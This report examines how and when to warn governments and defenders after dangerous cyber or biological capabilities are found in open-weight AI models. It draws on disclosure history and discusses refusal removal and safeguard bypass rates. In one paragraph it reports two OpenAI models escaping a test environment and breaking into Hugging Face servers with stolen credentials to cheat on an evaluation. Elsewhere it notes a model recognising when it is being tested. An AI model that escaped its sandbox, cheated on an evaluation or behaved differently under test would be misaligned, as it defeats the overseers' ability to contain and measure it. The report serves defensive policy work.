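# Warning governments and defenders after a dangerous capability is found in released AI model weights

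## What a warning can still achieve once the weights are public

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that together determine how it behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Sometimes a person discovers after publication that an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, meaning it can do something that seriously raises the risk of large-scale harm, such as developing software exploits or helping to design a pathogen. By then nobody can recall the files, but the people who could limit the damage (government agencies, software maintainers, DNA synthesis companies and health authorities) may still want to know. Somebody has to decide whether to tell them, how fast and in how much detail.

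Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text, is a mild example. Its developers released it in February 2025, having left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. Their own tests suggested that this had worked, since the model was very poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Eight months later, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) reported a harder test in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They scored how well the model's predictions tracked laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. As released, Evo 2 scored 0.034. Further training, which took a little over a day on a single high-end chip, raised that to 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The testers got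 about the same result without further training by reading the model's internal activity instead of its output, so the released model already contained some of the knowledge, which the developers' tests had missed.

The correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues state that their findings on Evo 2 do not show a real-world threat. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for protein models of 8 million to 650 million parameters. After at most 2,000 steps of further training, the filtered models performed as well as unfiltered models of the same size on a set of viruses that infect humans.

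Late discoveries like these are likely to continue, because test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make (through prompts, tools or further training) to bring out what a model can do. A developer can make a reasonable effort, release the weights, and then hear about a dangerous capability from someone who tried harder to find one.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that keeps its weights private can respond in several ways when it learns of a danger. Anthropic's systems, for instance, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research meant to make the chikungunya virus more harmful, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), and the company tightened the limits on such research in its latest models. These measures work only when requests pass through the company's own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading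 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator of AI models, lists what a developer permanently gives up by publishing its weights: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

A developer can't recall released weights because other people already have copies. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes open weights as having "no undo button", since people can copy and share them indefinitely. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that modified versions spread as easily as the original. Taking down the download page would inconvenience new users but leave every existing copy working.

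Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals of harmful requests. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to stop them refusing; Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at about 600. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, gives more lasting protection. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) estimates that it makes a model roughly ten times more resistant to tampering, but that current techniques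 still withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

The developer also cannot watch what happens to the weights after release. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying thousands of open models running outside the controls of the big AI platforms, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. Even a survey like that would miss a model on a computer with no internet connection.

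### Capability, vulnerability, misuse and incident

News coverage tends to run several kinds of finding together, and they call for different warnings.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way in. According to the trade site TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average in a simulated break-in, compared with step 11 for the strongest earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading US models.

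A vulnerability is a specific, exploitable flaw in a system, and it can usually be repaired. One example is CVE-2026-4747, a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system that a researcher found using Anthropic's model Claude. FreeBSD published a fix for all supported versions on 26 March 2026, according to the timeline in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a commentary on the security blog flyingpenguin. Kimi K3, by contrast, has no faulty line of code that Moonshot could correct in the copies already released, and the systems it puts at risk belong to organisations with no connection to Moonshot.

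When someone is already misusing a model, information about the attacker and the targets is more urgent than information about the model, because the attacker can be tracked and the targets alerted. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, described one Chinese-speaking attacker who was using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in Asia.

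When an incident has already caused harm, the first job is to contain it. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's closed models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for material that would help them cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. By OpenAI's account, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. The damage seems to have been modest. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the break-in compromised no customer data.

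A capability is the hardest of these to warn about, because nothing has gone wrong yet. It can also generate the others. People who use a model that is good at finding flaws will end up with a list of vulnerabilities, and they can report each one privately to the software's maintainers under existing disclosure arrangements.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. Their terms for the people involved are useful. The finder is whoever discovers the capability, whether the developer, a government evaluator, a security firm or an outside team such as Wei and colleagues. A coordinator receives reports, judges their urgency and passes them to the defenders, who can act on them. Defenders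 include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, network operators and companies that make DNA to order.

The developer of a closed model is often its most powerful defender. O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer can do on learning of a dangerous capability, such as restricting access, pausing deployment and securing the weights against theft. Very little on that list still works once the weights are public. The developer can lend its expertise or help others use the model to look for weaknesses. Computing firms can refuse to host the model, which has some effect for the very largest models because few people own the hardware to run them. Most of the work passes to people who have never dealt with the developer and may not know that the model exists, such as a hospital's network staff or a DNA company's order-screening team.

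### What buys defenders time

Countermeasures take time to build, and attackers must not exploit the capability in the meantime. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this requires either limited awareness, where malicious actors do not yet know that the capability is available, or limited access, where they know but have no system that has it.

A worked example for cyberattacks shows how much the value of a warning depends on limited access to the model. A company discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the government and tightens security around the model, and agencies work with the company to find flaws and get them patched. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, attacks, and achieves very little. Defenders had that year because access to the first model was limited. Even if the news had leaked in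 the first week, the hostile state would still have had to steal the model or train its own.

Publishing the weights removes this protection, and O'Brien and colleagues name premature open-sourcing as one way to lose it. Anyone who hears of the capability can then get it the same day, for little money. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

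Defenders are protected only until attackers notice the capability. This protection is weak because it can end the day another tester posts the same result. The finder also cannot tell how long it lasts, since attackers who have noticed have no reason to say so.

The access condition still holds to a small extent. Downloading Evo 2 did not by itself give anyone the recovered capability; someone had to know that further training would restore it, and then do the training. That still takes skill and money, but a careless warning could give people some of the skill they lack.

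### What is left for a warning to do

A warning can still prompt defenders to start work earlier. Several of the government responses that O'Brien and colleagues list need no control over the model, such as studying which infrastructure is exposed, checking whether other models of similar scale have the same capability, and asking DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more closely. In their second worked example, which concerns a biological design tool that is already open-source, governments follow progress in the field and gradually build countermeasures, which takes much longer than restricting access to a model. The benefit of a warning depends on how much sooner defenders start than they would have without it. The difference may be small, because the best closed models reach most cyber capabilities some months before open ones do, so a well-informed defender may already have had notice.

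A warning can also prompt defenders to use the model, which they can download like everyone else. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the July break-in, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, a model it had released only to selected organisations. Given the relevant code, the small models recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models in the test spotted the FreeBSD error when shown the function that contained it, The Decoder reported. Fort's company, AISLE, argues that the expertise built around a model matters more than the model, a view that suits its business of selling security tools.

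*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, describes a harder test. Two open-source models and three leading commercial ones all failed to find two of the flaws from the Mythos announcement without "extremely revealing hints". Recognising a flaw in ten lines of code is much easier than finding it in a million. Knowing only that some model is good at finding bugs is therefore of little use to a maintainer, who would also need to know the method. Defenders may benefit even less in biology. O'Brien and colleagues mention vaccine design as a possible use of such tools but accept that some dangerous capabilities have no defensive use.

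Finally, a finding can inform the next release. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. It did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The official tests of Kimi K3 in July may or may not have prompted this change. It does not affect existing copies of Kimi K3.

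Filtering the training data proved to be a weaker safeguard in Evo 2 than it had seemed. Even a late finding like this can still help developers who have not yet published their weights, by showing them why they should attack their own safeguards before relying on them. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI reports that it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level for biological risk.

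### Redundant, or an advertisement

A sceptic can argue that a warning about a model anyone can download is bound to fail, because it is redundant if attackers already know what the model can do and alerts them to the capability if they do not.

There is evidence both that a warning can come too late and that it can advertise the capability to attackers. Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), and they presumably needed no official notice to start. Lawfare, a national security publication, discussed a call by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and agreed that it is too late to keep offensive AI capabilities in benign hands, though its advice to prepare is itself a very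 general warning. Finders also use this reasoning to justify publishing. Wei and colleagues, for example, defend publishing their Evo 2 results partly because all the data and code they used were already public. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a finder with no trusted channel may go public too soon and accidentally alert malicious actors.

The sceptic's dilemma assumes, however, that attackers and defenders know the same things at the same time. A hacking group that tests every new model in its first week may already know about a capability that a water company does not. In that case, only the water company would learn anything from a warning. The warning could also go only to the water company, provided the recipients keep it to themselves. How often a warning helps in this way depends on who already knew and whether the people warned act differently as a result.

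## Confirming the finding and deciding whether it needs a warning

A finder usually starts with something less than a discovery, such as a surprising score, a transcript in which the model did more than anyone expected, or a second-hand report. Five questions help to decide whether it needs a warning, much as countries use a short questionnaire to decide whether to report an outbreak to the World Health Organization:

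1. Does the result reproduce?
2. How large is the marginal uplift, meaning how much more can a person do with this model than with what was already available?
3. Who could use the capability, and at what cost?
4. How long will it take others to notice?
5. Can any defender act on the news?

Reproducing a result before estimating its marginal uplift saves effort, because a finder who cannot reproduce the result has no need for the estimate. A capability that adds nothing to what people can already download seldom needs a warning, however alarming the demonstration looks.

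### How capabilities surface after release

Sometimes a tester gets better results simply by writing a better prompt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The prompt only told the model how to lay out its answer.

The software around a model can matter much more. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source software projects. AI agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that could coordinate and share information found 266. The coordinating agents also used about four times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The experiment used closed models, but anyone can build similar software around downloaded weights.

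Further training can bring out still more capability. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to later training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as the old one at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). So the weights that Z.ai published in June were closer to a strong hacking model than any test at the time could show, at least for someone with a developer's training budget.

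Outside evaluators also find things that the developer never looked for or published. According to CAISI, Z.ai released no cyber test results for GLM-5.2, so others had to test the model's cyber capabilities. Sometimes the first evidence is an attack, as with the hacker in Asia who used DeepSeek's models. An attack proves that somebody has used the capability, but investigators see only the traces and may struggle to tell how much of the work the person did rather than the model.

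### What two governments found in Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the weights were due. Like most finders, the agencies had to decide quickly what to say, with only some of the tests done.

The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score reflects how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, begins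 after the intruder has gained access, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's article on the assessment, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, reports the 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

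UK AISI and CAISI listed several limits to their evaluation. The simulated network had a deliberate route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the agencies ran only a selection of their tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability was based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, so the table compares what those models can do without them, which is more than an ordinary customer could get. TechInformed points out that the later of the 32 steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half of the work.

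### Whether the result reproduces

One success in ten attempts shows that K3 can complete the attack, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. The result of zero out of 41 needs even more caution, because a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with those tools and that amount of effort.

A finder also has to rule out mistakes in the setup. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. GLM-5.2 still scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in that report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. The stated standard error was only 0.9 points, so a change of setup can apparently move a score by more than the standard error accounts for. A lead of two or three points could therefore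 have come from the setup alone, but K3's lead of eight points is too large for that.

Testing a model through someone else's service adds another source of error. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3 after its release, found that some of its own figures on refusals and knowledge partly measured the hosting provider's filters. The group's measurements of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. K3 also showed almost every time that it recognised it was being tested, which makes it harder to know whether it would behave the same way outside testing.

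Memorisation can also inflate test results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after testers had told it not to, and so reached correct answers without working them out, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Any test built from published flaws, including ExploitBench, is open to this problem. A good check is to repeat the test on private tasks or on flaws published after the model's training data ended. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

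Governments do not seem to have followed up with fuller tests of K3. AISI said in July that it intended to test the model on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out, but it appears not to have published any such results by early December. The agencies still described their joint assessment as preliminary when they updated it on 12 August. By the end of that month Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a stronger model for evaluators to test. A finder who calls a first result "preliminary" should therefore expect that defenders may not get another.

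### How much the model adds

The size of the uplift depends on which models K3 is compared with. K3 is unimpressive next to the closed models in the table, but a criminal who wants no monitoring or risk of a ban cannot get the access to those models that the agencies had. The best existing alternative for that criminal was GLM-5.2. K3 was a real improvement on it, scoring a third more points on ExploitBench and getting six steps further through the network. The improvement was one of degree, since neither open model could turn a V8 flaw into arbitrary code execution.

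GLM-5.3 is a clearer case for concern. In Anthropic's tests, AsiaOne reported, it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. But in Irregular's tests it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate and slightly different set. An open model can evidently roughly match the Mythos rate at building an exploit for a single flaw while remaining far behind other models at carrying out a long attack. Telling defenders only that a model "matches Mythos at hacking" would mislead them about which of these abilities to prepare for.

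Removing refusals rarely adds to the uplift, because the models seldom refused before. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the practical exploit-building tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

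### Who could use it, and at what cost

K3 needs someone to direct it and find a way into the network. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company. This rules out some casual users, but not an organised criminal group.

The cost of running these models rules out very few people. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, roughly twice what AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

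Low prices matter because an attacker can try again. Suppose that K3's true success rate on the network is one in ten and that each attempt is independent. Then 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost as much as one with GLM-5.2, the total would be around $1,000. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told Johnson that cheaper models can now "come from behind and leapfrog" the best ones in this way, because users can afford to give them more time. Six months earlier, Ziegler said, an open model would have got lost partway through a long task. The calculation overstates an attacker's chances against a real company, because failed attempts had no penalty on the simulated network, while 21 failed break-ins at a real company may well attract attention.

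*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford. The model worked from security fixes that were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users.

### How long until others notice

Nobody could have counted on secrecy with Kimi K3, because ExploitBench is public and anyone could have run it on the model within days of the release. GLM-5.3 attracted attention even sooner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular and Japan's institute had both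 reported by the end of October. If a standard test would reveal a capability, the finder should assume that others will find it within a few weeks at most. A finding that took unusual training or specialist knowledge, like the recovery of Evo 2's abilities with viruses, may stay unknown to others for longer.

Defenders can often start preparing much earlier, when a closed model first shows the capability. To estimate how much time this gives them, AISI ran open and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and compared the open models with older closed models that scored about the same. On these tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it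 has fewer networks than tasks. This lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate may be a little too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

Estimates for GLM-5.3 fall in the same range. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne. Barry put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

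Anthropic used this interval with Mythos. The organisations that received it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those vulnerabilities still had to be repaired after they were found, so even that head start may have been too short for some of the software.

Finders should ideally give a general warning when closed models reach the capability, because most of this preparation time will be gone by the time an open model has it. For example, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. If the lag between closed and open models holds,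 people will be able to download a model that can do the same sometime in the first half of 2027. The lag is measured from past releases, though, and a single developer could suddenly shorten it by releasing a stronger open model.

### Whether any defender can act

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the obvious recipient for a warning about Lee's Firefox result. It could shorten the time between publishing a fix in its code and sending it to users, or hide the purpose of the most sensitive fixes until the update is ready. An early private warning could help Mozilla do this before other people tried to repeat Lee's result.

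It is much harder to say who should act on the K3 assessment. The organisations at risk are the great many with small, weakly defended networks. Most of the steps they can take are ones security agencies have recommended for years. AISI ends its assessment by pointing to existing advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

On these answers, K3 justified a prompt public notice and probably nothing more urgent. The evidence was good enough to show a moderate improvement over GLM-5.2. The attack took few resources, attackers were likely to notice quickly, and defenders had no special countermeasure to apply before the news became public. Publishing an assessment before the weights came out, with its limits plainly stated, was a reasonable response. The case for a private warning would have been much stronger if, for example, K3 had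 reliably broken one widely used product that its maker could still fix.

### Why biology is harder to judge

Testers can confirm that a cyber exploit works by running it, but they can't responsibly check a recipe for a pathogen that way, so biological evaluations often measure something easier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. The test didn't measure accuracy, so a model that gave long, confident and wrong instructions would look just as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. The result is good evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but weak evidence about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

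OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss examined capability more directly. For the biological part, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It then compared the result with its own closed model, o3, and with open-weight models that people could already download. The second comparison matters most for marginal uplift. The retrained gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but not substantially so. A finder with enough money and expertise could use the same method on weights that are already public. If even determined retraining adds little to what is available, there is probably nothing to warn about. However, this conclusion depends on how well the testers trained the model, and a stronger training method could overturn it later. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because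 the study informed its decision to release the model.

### False alarms and missed warnings

No set of tests will remove all doubt, so a finder has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is real, *B* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a warning would cause if it is not. A warning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a timely warning would prevent 20 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, a warning is worthwhile when *p* is above about 5%. *B* can be small even for a very dangerous capability, if defenders already know about it or can do nothing about it.

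A false alarm mostly burdens people who are already busy. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 became known as "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber responders were under strain. If a team spends a week on a result caused by memorised answers, it has a week less for flaws that attackers are using. It may also respond more slowly to the next warning.

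A missed or late warning leaves defenders less time to prepare. If the lag is four months, a finder who spends one month perfecting a test has used a quarter of it. If the finder instead dismisses the result because the model failed in the first setup, defenders may not learn of the capability until someone with better tools attacks them.

The finder can reduce this conflict by changing the audience, because *C* depends on who receives the warning. Asking one competent evaluator to repeat a test takes a few days of that person's time and is worth doing on fairly thin evidence. An alert to every hospital and water company in a country takes up thousands of people's time, so before asking for one, the finder should have a reproduced result and something useful for the recipients to do.

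## What software vulnerability disclosure offers and where it stops fitting

Over about thirty years, security researchers have worked out how to warn people about a dangerous software flaw without helping attackers use it. Their usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Someone who finds a dangerous capability in open weights can borrow several parts of CVD, but not its central one, delaying publication to allow a repair, because that requires somebody who can make the repair.

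### From private report to publication

The finder first sends a private report to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. If the vendor is hard to reach, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can go to a coordinator instead. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC says it contacts the vendor if it takes the case and tells the finder if it declines.

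The vendor acknowledges the report, then validates it by reproducing the flaw and judging its severity. Validation can take more work than discovery. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and pays six outside security firms to check the results. According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced almost 38,000 candidates by 2 November 2026, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

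While the vendor writes and tests a repair, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private, an arrangement called an embargo. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may still tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products are unaffected, and critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk.

The vendor or the coordinator also gives the flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD error, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Finally, the vendor releases the patch, and the finder or coordinator publishes an account of the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes the process as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

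### What the deadlines are for

A vendor under an open-ended embargo has little reason to hurry. CERT/CC therefore publishes 45 days after the first report. It publishes even without a patch because finders who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It usually publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

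Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, puts pressure on vendors by giving them 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team protects the vendor's customers by waiting another 30 days before publishing technical details. Willis (2021) explained that the extra month was for users to install the patch.

Patches were still reaching people too slowly. A chip supplier might fix its code months before phone makers passed the fix on to their customers. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would name the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and give the date its 90-day disclosure deadline expired (Willis, 2025). Companies that build on the product would then know to expect a patch. The notice would contain no technical details, to avoid helping attackers.

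AI is now shortening these periods. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. But shorter deadlines don't give projects more people to fix flaws. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects by early November, it knew of patches for 629. That share should rise because some of the reports were recent, but it is a weak basis for halving the time allowed.

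### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates the name of a website into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to make DNS servers store false addresses, so that someone who typed in a bank's name could arrive at a criminal's copy of its site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so almost every maker's DNS software had it.

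MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes a secret meeting of US government staff and engineers from the main vendors at Microsoft's campus that March. Some attendees flew in without knowing what the flaw was. They agreed to release a stopgap patch simultaneously, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. Before the patch, a forged reply had to match a random number with 65,536 possible values. The patch disguised the flaw and made attackers guess a second number as well, with about 16,000 possible values, which raised the number of combinations to about a billion.

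CERT contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds, according to its case study in *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008). In the first, it gave no details and only tried to find out which vendors made their own DNS software. In the second, it sent the technical explanation and the timetable. The details stayed secret for 14 weeks, until the vendors released the patch on 8 July.

Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days, but they held off for only 13. The administrators who ran the servers had to decide whether to install a patch that interfered with some firewalls, without knowing what it was for, and several security experts suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky won over two of the sceptics by explaining the flaw to them on a call. On 21 July, after another researcher had published a guess, a full explanation appeared on the website of Matasano Security,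 where one of those two worked. The company soon took it down, but copies had already spread. In a post that day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008) suggested that Matasano had written the text in advance and perhaps published it by accident.

Exploit code was public two days after the leak, and attacks had been confirmed by 30 July. Of the organisations' servers Faber monitored, 62% were vulnerable at the start and 25% still were a month later. He concluded that the long private phase had added very little risk, but that the leak had caused attacks before patching was complete.

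The 150 vendors kept the secret for months, but it came out within two weeks once the public knew there was something to look for. Still, the vendors could hardly have released the patch without announcing it, and the administrators' complaints were reasonable. Anyone who sends a warning without the details will get the same complaint, and should be ready to show why the work is worth doing.

### Meltdown and Spectre

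Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor chips that could let one program read another's private data. MacRumors (2018) reported that Google's Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws in June 2017 and gave them 90 days before disclosure. Intel (2018) told a congressional committee that Google published the flaws on 3 January 2018, so the embargo lasted at least twice that long.

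This time Intel left out the US government. It told US-CERT, the federal cyber-response team, only on 3 January, after the technology site The Register had begun reporting on the flaws. According to Reuters (2018), the company saw no need to inform the authorities earlier because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Current and former officials disagreed because the flaws could affect national security. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel's customers, some of them Chinese, had known for seven months before the government did, as Bay News 9 (2018) reported.

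CyberScoop summarised the companies' difficulty as telling enough vendors to fix the problem without telling so many that it leaked. MeriTalk reported that Art Manion of CERT/CC expected more cases like it because so many products share components. Intel's reasoning still seems too narrow. Although a government can't patch a processor, it can decide which of its own systems to protect first, which is useful before an attack as well as after one.

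### Where a capability breaks the comparison

Intel and its partners mostly told those who could help build the repair. Under that rule, nobody would be told about a dangerous capability in open weights, because not even the developer can repair the copies already downloaded. A 90-day deadline before publication puts pressure on a vendor because the vendor can repair the flaw and would be embarrassed if it had not. The deadline doesn't work on a hospital that Kimi K3 puts at risk, because the hospital did not build the model and a threat to publish only leaves it less time to prepare.

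K3's ability to break into company networks would not qualify for a CVE identifier. The definition of a vulnerability behind the CVE system, quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, and this ability does no harm to K3 itself. Without an identifier, two people discussing "the K3 problem" may mean different things, such as the original weights, a retrained version or a hosted copy with filters. A finder therefore has to name the exact version and describe the tools and training used with it.

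One dangerous capability can also require many different repairs. In 2008, about 150 vendors could adopt the same fix. A model that is good at finding flaws in many kinds of software creates a separate repair job for every flaw and every maintainer, as Anthropic's thousands of reports illustrate. CVD can handle each of those flaws, but it does much less for a small network where nobody has installed last year's patches. In biology, too, defences are spread across organisations. A DNA company can improve its order screening and a health authority can prepare treatments, but doing one does not remove the need for the other.

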